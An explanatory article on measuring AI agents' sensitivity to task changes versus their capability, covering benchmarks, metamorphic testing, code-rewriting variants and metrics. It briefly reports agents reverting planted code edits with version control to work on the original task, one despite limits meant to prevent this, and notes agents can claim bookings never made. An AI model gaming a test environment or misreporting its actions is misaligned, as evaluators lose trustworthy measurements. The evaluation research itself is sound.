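# Measuring how sensitive an AI agent is to changes in its task, and how this differs from measuring its capability

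## What does it mean for an agent to be sensitive to changes in its task?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions in an environment to complete a task, such as repairing a program, moving a cup with a robot arm or changing an airline booking. Its sensitivity is how much its success or behaviour changes when someone modifies the task or the environment. Researchers usually test an agent by counting how many tasks it completes from a fixed list. That count doesn't show whether the agent would still complete them if the wording, layout or data were slightly different, so researchers also measure its sensitivity.

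The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, includes both OpenAI's description, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic based on language models directing their own use of tools. The broad sense used above covers both, as well as game-playing programs and robots.

### An agent that rebooks flights

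Suppose an airline has an agent that changes customers' bookings. A passenger writes that she has a seat from Boston to Denver on 10 March and needs to fly on the morning of 12 March instead. The agent looks up her reservation, searches for flights on the 12th, reads the fare rules, proposes the 8:15 flight, waits for her to agree and changes the reservation. The database, the search tool, the fare rules and the passenger make up the agent's environment.

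This agent is built around a language model, which only produces text and cannot change a reservation by itself. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes in the passenger's message, offers the model a set of tools, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together, so a failure can come from either.

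To test the agent, the airline needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for judging success. Say it has 100 rebookings. One attempt at one task is a run, and the share of runs that succeed is the success rate. The rule should depend on the state of the environment and not on the agent's own account, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) follows this principle in a simulated airline with 300 flights between 20 American cities. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. Such rules can still misjudge a run. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking task in the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result,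 which counted as a failure.

The computers that run the test also affect an agent's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

### Two agents with the same score

Agent A and agent B each complete 80 of the 100 rebookings. This figure is their raw capability, which means how often, or how well, an agent succeeds on the original tasks. The supplier then updates the flight-search tool so that it returns dates as 12 Mar 2027 instead of 2027-03-12. The flights, passengers and right answers stay the same. On the changed tasks, agent A completes 79 and agent B completes 45.

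*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates robustness with nearly the same case, a flight database whose date format changes after an update. Robustness is low sensitivity to changes that should not matter. A draft glossary from NIST, the American standards agency, defines it more generally as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this definition and urges NIST to build on it.

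With only the first pair of numbers, the airline has no reason to prefer either agent. The second pair shows that at least 35 of the tasks B had completed went wrong when the dates were written differently. A supplier could cause this overnight without anyone changing the agent, and B would then fail on more than half of requests instead of one in five. A second airline, whose database has always written dates the new way, should expect a success rate nearer 45% than 80% from B on the first day. Neither airline learns how A would handle a reworded request, because the test changed only the dates.

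Rabanser and colleagues grant that an agent with perfect accuracy would not need a separate measurement of reliability, but they point out that present agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The case for measuring sensitivity separately is stronger, because even a perfect score covers only the original tasks. An agent could complete all 100 original rebookings and still fail when the dates change.

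Engineers in older fields routinely test machines outside normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator, which requires tests of aircraft sensors at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration. The sensors will meet such conditions in service, and their performance in normal conditions does not show whether they will then get gradually worse or fail suddenly. One car-safety standard deals specifically with failures that occur while every component works as designed, for example because a sensor has reached its limits. Agent B's situation was similar, since nothing had broken. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a single benchmark run to testing a car once in perfect weather and declaring it safe.

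The comparison with aircraft is limited because an aircraft maker can specify the range of temperatures its sensors must survive, whereas an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when it was designed. Whoever tests an agent therefore has to choose which changes to try.

### Three kinds of modification

A variant is a modified version of a task, and a family is an original task together with its variants. How an agent should act on a variant depends on how the modification changed the task.

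A meaning-preserving modification leaves the task, its difficulty and the way success is judged unchanged. The new date format is an example. Writing the dates as 03/12/2027 would not be, because Americans read that as 12 March and most Europeans read it as 3 December, so the agent would have to guess which was meant.

In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue that a task is identified by the facts that must stay fixed, the relations between them and the outcome that counts as completion, rather than by its text or one particular plan for finishing it. In their example, an agent has to pay an invoice. Changing the payee changes the task, but disabling one payment route doesn't if another approved route can still pay the same payee. For the rebooking, the fixed facts would be the passenger, her reservation, the route, and a morning seat on 12 March.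 If the airline withdrew its "change flight" function but still allowed the agent to cancel and book again on the same terms, the passenger's task would be the same. It might also be harder, and a tester would have to check that before calling the change meaning-preserving.

A simplification makes the task easier, or no harder, for someone who understands it. Suppose the tester removes every flight on 12 March except the 8:15. The agent no longer has to compare times, and a human clerk would do at least as well as before. If the agent succeeded with twelve flights on the list but fails with one, the task's difficulty does not explain the failure.

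A meaning-changing modification alters what the agent should do. If the passenger asks for 13 March instead of 12 March, an agent that books the 12th has made a mistake. This edit replaces only one digit, far less than the change of date format, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the task's meaning.

Ideally, an agent would ignore changes that preserve the task's meaning, do no worse when the task is simplified, and respond correctly when the meaning changes. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, name two of these requirements for robots. Decision invariance means keeping the right action when the instruction is reworded but the task stays the same, and decision sensitivity means switching to the new right action when the task changes. Both measures require a correct decision before and after the edit, so a robot that picks the same wrong object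 twice does not count as invariant. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) applies similar requirements to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Edits that preserve the task should leave behaviour largely unchanged, while edits that break its meaning should clearly change behaviour.

An agent can therefore be too insensitive to changes in its task as well as too sensitive. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of recorded runs in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop. They replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx", kept the history and the current observation, and told the models that they could ask for clarification, which was the sensible thing to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action instead in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in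 the laboratory and 95% in the shop. The household figure was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when a choice was still open. The history arguably often made a guess plausible, but a shopping page with every option already selected suggests a purchase without showing that the customer wanted that product.

The same researchers also replaced the task with another complete task, chosen so that the next action in the recording would be wrong. They tested models at several points during fine-tuning, which here meant further training on examples of completed tasks. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated its new task, which was to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in the drawer.

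A test that rewarded only stability would not detect an agent that ignores changes in what it is asked to do. For example, an agent that always books travel for 12 March, whatever the passenger writes, would pass every rewording of a request for 12 March.

### Variation between identical runs

An agent's behaviour can also vary between runs of the same task. This run-to-run variation is distinct from sensitivity, which concerns how behaviour changes when the task changes. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs can diverge early and end differently. Turning this randomness off does not remove all the variation. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where the models allowed and still expected differences from sources such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. They describe an airline agent that grants a refund for three of five identical requests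 and refuses it for the other two.

Princeton University's comment to NIST lists inconsistency under identical conditions separately from brittleness to rewording. This distinction affects how to interpret the results for agents A and B. If A reran the 100 original tasks, it could easily score 77 or 83, so its drop from 80 to 79 is not evidence of sensitivity. B's drop to 45 is much harder to explain by chance.

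Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits work such as coding, where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for work such as customer service, where every caller expects the right treatment. The two measures are equal for a single run, and the gap between them widens as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, but about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

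Agents with the same average success rate of 80% can behave very differently. One might complete the same 80 of 100 tasks every time, so the share of tasks it completes on every run is also 80%, however often the tester repeats them. Another might have an 80% chance of success on every task, so it would complete a given task in all five of five runs only about a third of the time. An airline could use the first agent by having a human handle the 20 kinds of request it fails, but this wouldn't work for the second, which might fail on any request.

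Real agents tend to fall in between. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it completed about 61% of their online-shop tasks on a single try, but its average chance of completing a task on all of eight tries was under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance, the second figure would have been about 2%, so a good part of the successes must have come from tasks the model nearly always got right. In their setup, a language model plays the customer and phrases the same request differently from run to run, so pass^k also partly measures sensitivity to wording.

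When the repeated tasks are identical, neither measure shows how sensitive an agent is to changes in them. Agent B could complete the same 80 rebookings in every run for a month and still complete only 45 when the dates change.

### Generalisation and shortcuts

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) defines generalisation as finding the correct behaviour and performing well in environments that are similar in meaning to familiar ones. Agents can generalise to different degrees. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most language-model agents trained in one set of environments also improved in unfamiliar ones, but they did clearly worse there than in the environments they were trained in.

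A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in familiar tasks but isn't the reason that action is right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. An image classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them does well on ordinary photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach.

Agent B may have relied on a shortcut, matching the pattern of digits in a date without working out which day it meant. Or B's scaffold may contain a few lines of code that read only the old date format and return an error for anything else, in which case the model never saw the new dates and may understand them well. A drop from 80 to 45 is consistent with both explanations. Passengers miss their flights in either case, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model's competence generalises.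 Running the changed tasks again with B's model in A's scaffold would be an easy way to start telling the two explanations apart.

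## How can a task be changed without changing what it asks?

Agents A and B faced a single change, which clearly left the correct bookings the same. A thorough test needs hundreds of changed tasks and a way to judge success on each one. Software engineers have long used a technique called metamorphic testing for a similar problem, checking a program when they don't know the correct output.

### Checking one output against another

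*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the technique with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose the program reports that the shortest route from X to Y has length 34. Confirming this in a large network would mean solving the whole problem again another way. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from Y to X must be the same length, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare the results. If the second answer is 31, the program contains an error, even though the tester still doesn't know the true distance. In a network with one-way links, the two lengths can differ, so choosing a valid check takes knowledge of the problem.

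This kind of rule connects the outputs for two or more related inputs, and testers call it a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe four steps: choose an original input, transform it, run the program on both versions, and check whether the outputs satisfy the relation. Their example is a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, so a program that labels them differently has made at least one mistake. A program that labels both negative satisfies the relation even though both labels are wrong.

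The same method works on language models. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which features glaciers form. The sentence doesn't answer the question, and the model correctly replied "unknown". When they inserted random spaces into the text, the model answered "cirque". They could detect the error without an answer key because the two answers didn't match.

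Comparing text is less useful for agents, because two runs can take different actions, write different messages and both succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore evaluates agents by the final state of the environment, as τ-bench does, and applies the same check after the request is reworded. Here the tester does know what success looks like on the original task, and can use the metamorphic relation to apply that check to every variant.

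An agent's results vary from run to run, so the relation has to hold between success rates over many runs. To measure this variation, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes the unchanged problem as one of its eight transformations.

### What testers can change

Testers can alter almost any part of a task. The table gives a small example of each common kind of change, along with a similar edit that would change what the task asks.

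| What changes | Original | Variant | When it is no longer the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | "Cancel my subscription" | "End my plan" | The customer has a subscription and a separate payment plan |
| Names | A tool called Go | The same tool, called NavigateTo | The new name suggests a different action |
| Order | "A morning flight, with an aisle seat" | "An aisle seat, on a morning flight" | The order showed which wish mattered more |
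| Data format | A record lists the fare before the seat | The record lists the seat before the fare | The columns have no labels |
| Tool interface | The date is one piece of text | Year, month and day are separate numbers | The tool no longer accepts the date needed |
| Layout | An app with a light background | The same app with a dark background | A necessary button is hidden |
| Injected faults | A flight search works at once | The search times out once, then works | The search never works |

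Some of these changes matter much more than others. Rabanser and colleagues, whose examples include the reworded subscription request, tested 15 models with paraphrases, format changes and tool faults. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats, but paraphrasing affected some far more than others. Appearance can affect success even on very simple tasks. *OpenApps* (2025) used 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, and varied the look and content of the apps in eight ways. Success rates differed considerably between versions of the apps.

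Testers have an especially wide choice of changes to tool interfaces. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renames all 13 tools in a simulated household. In another version, it replaces three tools for moving to, opening and closing containers with a single tool that has three settings. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares different ways of representing the same set of actions, after checking that they are equivalent. Testers can also replace the names that identify a well-known software project, since an agent may remember the project from training.

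A change can make a task harder without changing its goal. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes variants in which a tool takes Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, so the agent has to do an extra calculation. The paper's remedy for tool errors helped agents choose the right tool and form a valid call after interface changes, but it barely reduced the number of wrong values. Injected faults also add work, since the agent has to notice the fault and try again. Gupta's list of faults ranges from brief time-outs to a suspended account. Retrying can't fix a suspended account, so it would be unfair to count that failure as sensitivity.

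Gupta's results combine the effects of several kinds of change. Across 20 tasks, the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with the most heavily modified ones. Those included irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and paraphrases, as well as lighter changes such as synonyms and reordering. A customer who writes "Tuesday, no, make that Wednesday" gives the agent more to keep track of, so the drop of nearly 9 points doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

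Other test suites deliberately include changes that alter what the agent should do. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) has requests that leave out information or contradict themselves, and a sensible agent might respond to these with a question. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents rarely questioned altered inputs and often passed on corrupted information without checking it. This is useful evidence about carelessness, but an agent that must detect and repair a corrupted input has an additional job, even if the final goal is the same.

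A single change that may not preserve a task's meaning can affect a study's conclusions. De Zarzà and colleagues tested seven models on 19 science problems, which they paraphrased, reordered, lengthened, shortened or placed in an academic or business setting. They also added contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions. This last change disrupted every family of models and lowered the score by as much as 0.45, where 1 means a perfect match with the reference solution. They acknowledge that adding contrasts doesn't strictly preserve meaning, so the result is weak evidence that models are sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

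### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Programming tasks allow a stricter test, because a tester can rewrite a program extensively and then run it to check whether it still behaves the same way. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Each task gives the agent a repository (a project's collection of files) and an issue (a written description of what needs fixing). After the repair, one set of tests that failed at the start must pass, and another set that passed at the start must still pass.

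The researchers rewrote the repository before the agent saw it, but left the issue and the test files unchanged. A valid rewrite had to be observationally equivalent to the original. This means that for every possible input, both versions return the same value or raise the same error, have the same effects outside the program, and either both stop or both run forever. If each kind of edit preserves this equivalence, a tester can apply thousands of edits in a row and the result will still be equivalent to the original.

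They used 14 kinds of edit. Nine rewrite existing code, and the last five in the table add code that has no effect.

| Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|
| If Else Switcher | Swaps the two branches of a condition and reverses the condition |
| And Condition Splitter | Turns `if a and b` into `if a` with `if b` inside it |
| Comparison Swapper | Turns `a < b` into `b > a` |
| Double Negation Injector | Turns `if ready` into `if not not (ready)` |
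| While Loop Unrolling | Writes out one pass of a loop separately |
| For Loop Rewriting | Replaces a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop |
| Commutative Operand Permuter | Turns `a + b` into `b + a` |
| Local Variable Renamer | Replaces the name of a variable, if possible with a synonym |
| String Literal Splitter | Turns `"error"` into `"er" + "ror"` |
| If True Wrapper | Puts code inside a condition that is always true |
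| Try Except Injector | Adds error handling that passes every error on unchanged |
| Dead Code Injector | Adds a block that never runs |
| Dead String Assignment | Stores a phrase from the issue in a variable that nothing reads |
| Dead Method Injection | Adds a method named after one in the issue, whose body never runs |

Even the simplest of these edits can change what a program does. Swapping `a` and `b` in `a + b` is harmless if they are numbers, but if they are pieces of text, it can turn "airport" into "portair". The researchers therefore used a tool to identify the type of data each variable holds, and skipped the edit wherever the tool couldn't determine the type. Adding unused code can also change behaviour, because some programs inspect their own variables or methods. The researchers excluded functions and classes where they found signs of this.

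To produce each variant, a program called the untargeted generator picks three of the 14 transformations at random. For each one, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and uses it to decide which source files to edit, but always includes the files that a known correct repair would change. Within each chosen file, it edits 70% of the places where the transformation applies. Some variants therefore differ from the original in a few files and others almost everywhere. The edits targeted a median of 6.9% of source lines in the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 7.7% in the SWE-bench Pro tasks, not counting newly inserted lines.

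The two transformations that plant words from the issue use at most five words or phrases and plant each in at most ten files. The researchers set these limits because, without them, agents often noticed the edits and restored the original repository with a version-control command. An agent that does this is working on the original task again, so its result is little evidence of how it would have handled the variant.

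Two checks support the claim that the variants behave like the originals. First, the researchers applied each transformation on its own, everywhere it could be applied, to three large projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. Then, for each variant in the experiment, they ran the task's own tests before the agent started and kept the variant only if every test gave the same result as on the original.

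### From variants to a measured drop

Mahmud and colleagues define the degradation on a task as

Δ = p − μ,

where p is the agent's chance of solving the original and μ is its average chance of solving a variant that the generator might produce. If an agent solves the original in 18 of 20 runs and solves 15 of 20 variants, the estimated degradation is 90% − 75%, or 15 percentage points. A negative value means that the agent did better on the variants.

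For each task, the researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 variants. One run per variant may seem too few, because an agent can fail by bad luck. But their aim was to estimate the average over variants, and for this purpose a run on a new variant is worth more than a repeated run on an old one. If a tester has R runs and spends K of them on each variant, the variance of the estimated average is

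(Kσ² + ν) / R.

Here σ² measures how much the chance of success differs between variants, and ν is the average variance of a single run on a given variant. The total is smallest when K is 1.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving half of the variants and a 50% chance of solving the other half. One run on each of 20 variants estimates its average success rate with a standard error, or typical error from chance, of about 10 percentage points. Five runs on each of four variants use the same budget but give a standard error of about 14 points, because the four variants may happen to be mostly easy or mostly hard. However, single runs can't show which variants are hard, so a tester who wants to know that has to repeat them.

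The experiment covered 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. The four models were Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model ran in two scaffolds: mini-SWE agent, which gives the model only a command line, and OpenCode, which offers many tools and can delegate parts of the work to other agents. The combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark made 16 configurations, with 17,280 runs in total.

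Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. These significance results rely on approximate methods for calculating uncertainty. The researchers also calculated a stricter bound that holds for any number of runs, but its margin of 7 to 8 points is too wide to confirm a drop in any configuration.

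The effect varied widely between tasks. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point average drop, while on another, MiniMax's success rate in OpenCode rose by 55 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen's success rate fell by 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent but by 5.2 points in OpenCode, so the drop also depends on the scaffold and isn't a fixed property of the model.

Successful runs also tended to cost more on the rewritten code. On SWE-bench Verified, their cost rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%, and they took up to 9.9% more steps. Opus in mini-SWE agent instead took about 20% fewer steps, but wrote so much more in each that its cost still rose slightly. On SWE-bench Pro, the extra cost appeared mainly in OpenCode. Success rates don't measure cost or steps, so an agent can look unaffected by a change that made it work harder for the same result.

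The selection of tasks probably made the drops larger than they would be across the full benchmarks. The researchers chose tasks that Opus had already solved, since an agent that always fails the original can't do worse on a variant. They then reran the originals 20 times so that a lucky success during selection would not count towards the drop.

To find out how the edits caused failures, the researchers read 20 recorded runs closely. They picked many because something unusual had happened, so the runs illustrate what can go wrong but not how often. In one, Opus searched the code for a word from the issue, and several planted phrases misled it. In another, Kimi saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a piece of text that the generator had split in two, and submitted its incorrect repair. Opus sometimes tidied up the edited code as well, which made its repair larger and riskier. MiniMax looked at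 the project's history, saw that the strange code had arrived in the latest update, and reversed that update despite the limits meant to prevent this.

### Average variants and worst variants

The generator picks edits at random, regardless of how agents perform, so the study estimates the average effect of its variants. A tester could instead search for the variants on which an agent fails. Suppose an agent handles 19 of 20 rewordings of a request every time and always fails on the other one. Its success rate is 95% on average but zero on the worst rewording. An airline needs the average to estimate how many ordinary customers will get the right booking, while a bank that expects attackers to try many wordings until one works should care about the worst case.

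Random sampling gives some information about the worst case, because the most harmful variants must do at least as much damage as the average. But it may easily miss a rare wording that always causes failure. A search is better at finding such wordings, though its result depends on how long the tester looks. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors at all, a tester can probably build a test set on which it scores zero. The score on such a test set therefore reveals almost nothing about the model's capability.

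A tester who selects variants for failure and then reports the result as if it were an average will overstate the drop in the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success on the original task, 90% on half of the variants and 60% on the other half. Its average on the variants is also 75%, so there is no drop. But if the tester runs each variant once, keeps only the failures and counts those same runs as the result, the success rate is zero and the apparent drop is 75 points.

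Running the kept variants again removes the effect of bad luck but not all of the bias. The agent is four times as likely to fail on a hard variant as on an easy one, so four-fifths of the kept variants are hard. Its expected success rate on new runs is 66%, which still looks like a drop of 9 points. The comparison is unfair because the original task went through no such filter.

Using a different model as the filter reduces the bias only insofar as the two models fail on different things. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that stronger filter models disrupted the ranking of the models under test, and warned that such a test set may overstate the difficulty for the model used to build it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) still used model failures as a filter in *Humanity's First Exam*, keeping a variant only if at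 least one of seven models had failed on it. But they filtered their original questions in a similar way, which makes the comparison between originals and variants fairer.

### What validity checks cannot guarantee

Observational equivalence is a claim about every possible input, but tests cover only some of them, so Mahmud and colleagues describe their checks as evidence rather than proof. If a rewrite changed behaviour in a case that no test covers, the agent might reasonably respond to that change, and the tester would mistake the response for sensitivity.

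A more serious gap is that a variant can behave exactly like the original and still be harder to work with. Planted phrases would also mislead a human programmer who searched for words from the issue, and conditions wrapped in pointless logic take anyone longer to read. The study therefore shows that the required repair and the tests stayed the same, but not that the task remained equally difficult. Some of the 6.7 points may reflect code that would slow down any competent programmer. The researchers describe a generator restricted to six ordinary kinds of rewriting, such as swapping branches and renaming variables. It would exclude the planted phrases, but they have not run it. Having programmers attempt both versions would be a more direct check of difficulty.

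Checks on ordinary language are weaker still, because nobody can run a sentence to see whether it means the same as another. In LLMORPH, a model paraphrases some of the inputs, and a program decides whether two answers are similar enough to count as the same. Cho and colleagues examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the transformation and the task. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) identifies two causes of false alarms. A paraphrase or misspelling can accidentally change the meaning, and two different answers can both be acceptable. The second problem mostly disappears when an agent's success is judged by the final state of a database, but a faulty paraphrase can still change which booking the agent is asked to make.

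Human review catches many of these mistakes. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that had already passed a check with human volunteers, and threw out 115 of them for faults such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers or variants that had drifted from the original. They had explicitly aimed to keep the logic and difficulty the same when writing the variants, so a test that relies on unaudited paraphrases could contain many invalid ones.

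Finally, an agent may never meet some valid variants in practice. Programmers rename variables and swap branches, but they rarely write `not not (ready)` or split an error message in half. The average drop in the study applies to the mix of edits that its generator produces. A company that wants to predict how an agent will handle the company's code would need a generator that imitates how its programmers write.

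## Which number separates sensitivity from capability?

Agents A and B both completed 80% of the original rebookings, so the airline could compare their results on the changed tasks directly. But most agents start from different scores. Suppose one agent falls from 90% to 80% and another from 30% to 20%. Which agent is more sensitive depends on the formula used. It also depends on what the starting scores mean, since each comes from one version of every task.

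### What a capability score estimates

Most benchmarks pose each task in a single wording and report the share of successes. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads this share as a measure of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. The usual choice is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and comes from the study of human exams. It assumes that the score on task i is

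φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the agent's true score on the task and εᵢ is a random error that averages zero. Overall capability is the average of θᵢ across tasks, and repeating the benchmark gives a better estimate of it.

Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI models aren't purely random, because they often depend on how someone words or formats the question. They add a term for this effect:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

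Here xᵢ is the version of the task, and s(xᵢ) is how much that version raises or lowers the score. Other terms can cover the model's settings and the surrounding conversation. The key assumption is that s averages zero over all natural ways of posing the task. An agent's capability on a task is therefore its expected success over those versions.

Suppose an agent completes a rebooking in 60% of runs, averaged over the ways passengers phrase the request, but in 75% of runs with the benchmark's phrasing. Then s is 15 percentage points for that phrasing. Running the same text a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the 75%, when the number we want is 60%. Such shifts can add up over a whole benchmark, because the same people or the same program usually write all the tasks, and their shared style can shift scores in the same direction. The shifts would partly cancel if each task's wording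 were chosen independently.

To see how large the bias can be, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight kinds of short question, such as which of two sentences is sarcastic, using about 20 phrasings per question. The score on the original wording differed from the average over phrasings by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the rhyming questions, the original wording understated one model's performance and overstated two others'. Rephrasing also reversed some rankings between larger and smaller models. In a smaller check with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, these differences were mostly between 0 and 8 points on film recommendations.

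Adding phrasings removes the bias only if they resemble the ones people use. As the tester adds more, the estimate approaches θᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the average shift over the phrasings the tester generated. If those phrasings are unnatural or faulty, δᵢ can be large too. For example, one original question in the study asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The variant printed beside it offers "bear" or "wear", which both rhyme with "declare", so the variant has no single right answer.

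On this view, if an agent scores 75% on the original wording and 60% on natural rewordings, one can say either that rewording lowered its score by 15 points or that the benchmark overstated its capability by 15 points. The original wording has no special status unless it is the one users will type.

Other theories define capability differently. In item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, the chance of success depends on the gap between the agent's ability θ and the task's difficulty b. The simplest version is

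chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Solving hard tasks then indicates more ability than solving easy ones. One model in Jo and Wilson's study was equally accurate on two kinds of question but had a higher estimated ability on the harder kind. Cognitive diagnostic models instead treat capability as a set of separate skills. A rebooking might require reading dates and applying fare rules. An agent can still make a mistake despite having both skills, or guess correctly despite lacking one.

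Bayesian network models add links between skills, so that one can depend on another. Using such a model, Jo and Wilson attributed some poor answers to missing world knowledge instead of weak social reasoning, which was the explanation under the simpler skill model. Response-time models also account for speed, but an AI system's response time depends heavily on its hardware, so the amount of computation is a better measure of effort. None of these theories is correct for every purpose, but item response theory helps to explain why simple formulas for a drop can disagree.

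### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Let p be an agent's success rate on the original tasks and q its success rate on the variants. Agent C falls from 90% to 80%, and agent D from 30% to 20%.

| Number | Formula | Agent C | Agent D | More sensitive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p − q | 10 points | 10 points | Tie |
| Ratio | q / p | 0.89 | 0.67 | D |
| Odds ratio | [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 0.44 | 0.58 | C |

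The difference is the number of extra failures, which is 10 per 100 tasks for both agents. The ratio is the share of the original success rate that remains, which is eight-ninths for C and two-thirds for D. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. C's odds fell from 9 to 4, while D's fell from about 0.43 to 0.25. C's failures doubled from 10 to 20 per 100 tasks, while D's rose from 70 to 80.

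Each number relies on an assumption about how a change causes failures. If a new date format crashes the scaffold in one run out of nine, regardless of the agent's ability, every agent keeps eight-ninths of its success rate, so the ratio would be 0.89 for all of them. C's drop fits this pattern exactly. Under the same pattern, D would have fallen only to about 27%, so D looks unusually sensitive.

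Now suppose the change makes every task harder by the same amount. In the simple version of item response theory, the odds of success are e^(θ − b), so raising the difficulty b multiplies every agent's odds by the same factor. A change that takes C from 90% to 80% would take D from 30% to 16%. D actually scored 20%, so it looks less sensitive than C. This calculation is exact only when the tasks are equally difficult. If they vary in difficulty, the odds ratio of the overall success rates can differ between agents even though the change affects each task equally.

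The disagreement also occurs in real results. In *AgentPerturb*, the average score across ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. The score fell by more points on APEX-Agents (15.3 versus 6.6) but by a larger percentage on Toolathlon (26.4% versus 21.8%). If the scores are success rates, the odds of success fell more on APEX-Agents, with an odds ratio of about 0.52 versus 0.68.

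*AgentPerturb* uses the relative loss because a model with a low original score can lose fewer points, so subtraction alone could make it seem robust. This is a good reason not to rely on the difference, but it doesn't show that dividing is the right correction. The result also depends on the order of the calculation. The 26.4% figure comes from comparing the two averages, whereas averaging each model's relative loss gives 29.9%, because the models with the lowest Toolathlon scores had some of the largest relative losses.

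When two agents have the same original score, all three numbers rank them the same way. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks. On the altered tasks, Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen scored 36.4, so Qwen lost more by all three formulas. Some altered tasks have missing or false information, so these drops measure more than sensitivity to harmless rewording.

### Limits at the top and bottom of the scale

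A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this distorts comparisons near either end. If a change adds one unit of difficulty in the formula above, an agent that succeeded 50% of the time falls 23 points, to 27%. With the same change, an agent at 99.3% falls only about 1 point, to 98.2%, and an agent at 5% falls only about 3 points, to 1.9%.

The small drop near the top is a ceiling effect. The tasks are so easy for the agent that it can still succeed when they become harder. The small drop near the bottom is a floor effect, since an agent that fails nearly everything has few successes to lose. Neither small drop shows that the agent would be robust on tasks of medium difficulty.

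Better models can look more sensitive partly because they have more accuracy to lose. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models with higher accuracy on unmodified science problems can lose more accuracy when the problems are modified. If a tester measures the loss by subtraction, a floor effect can explain part of such a pattern, because a model that solves 20% of the problems cannot lose 30 percentage points.

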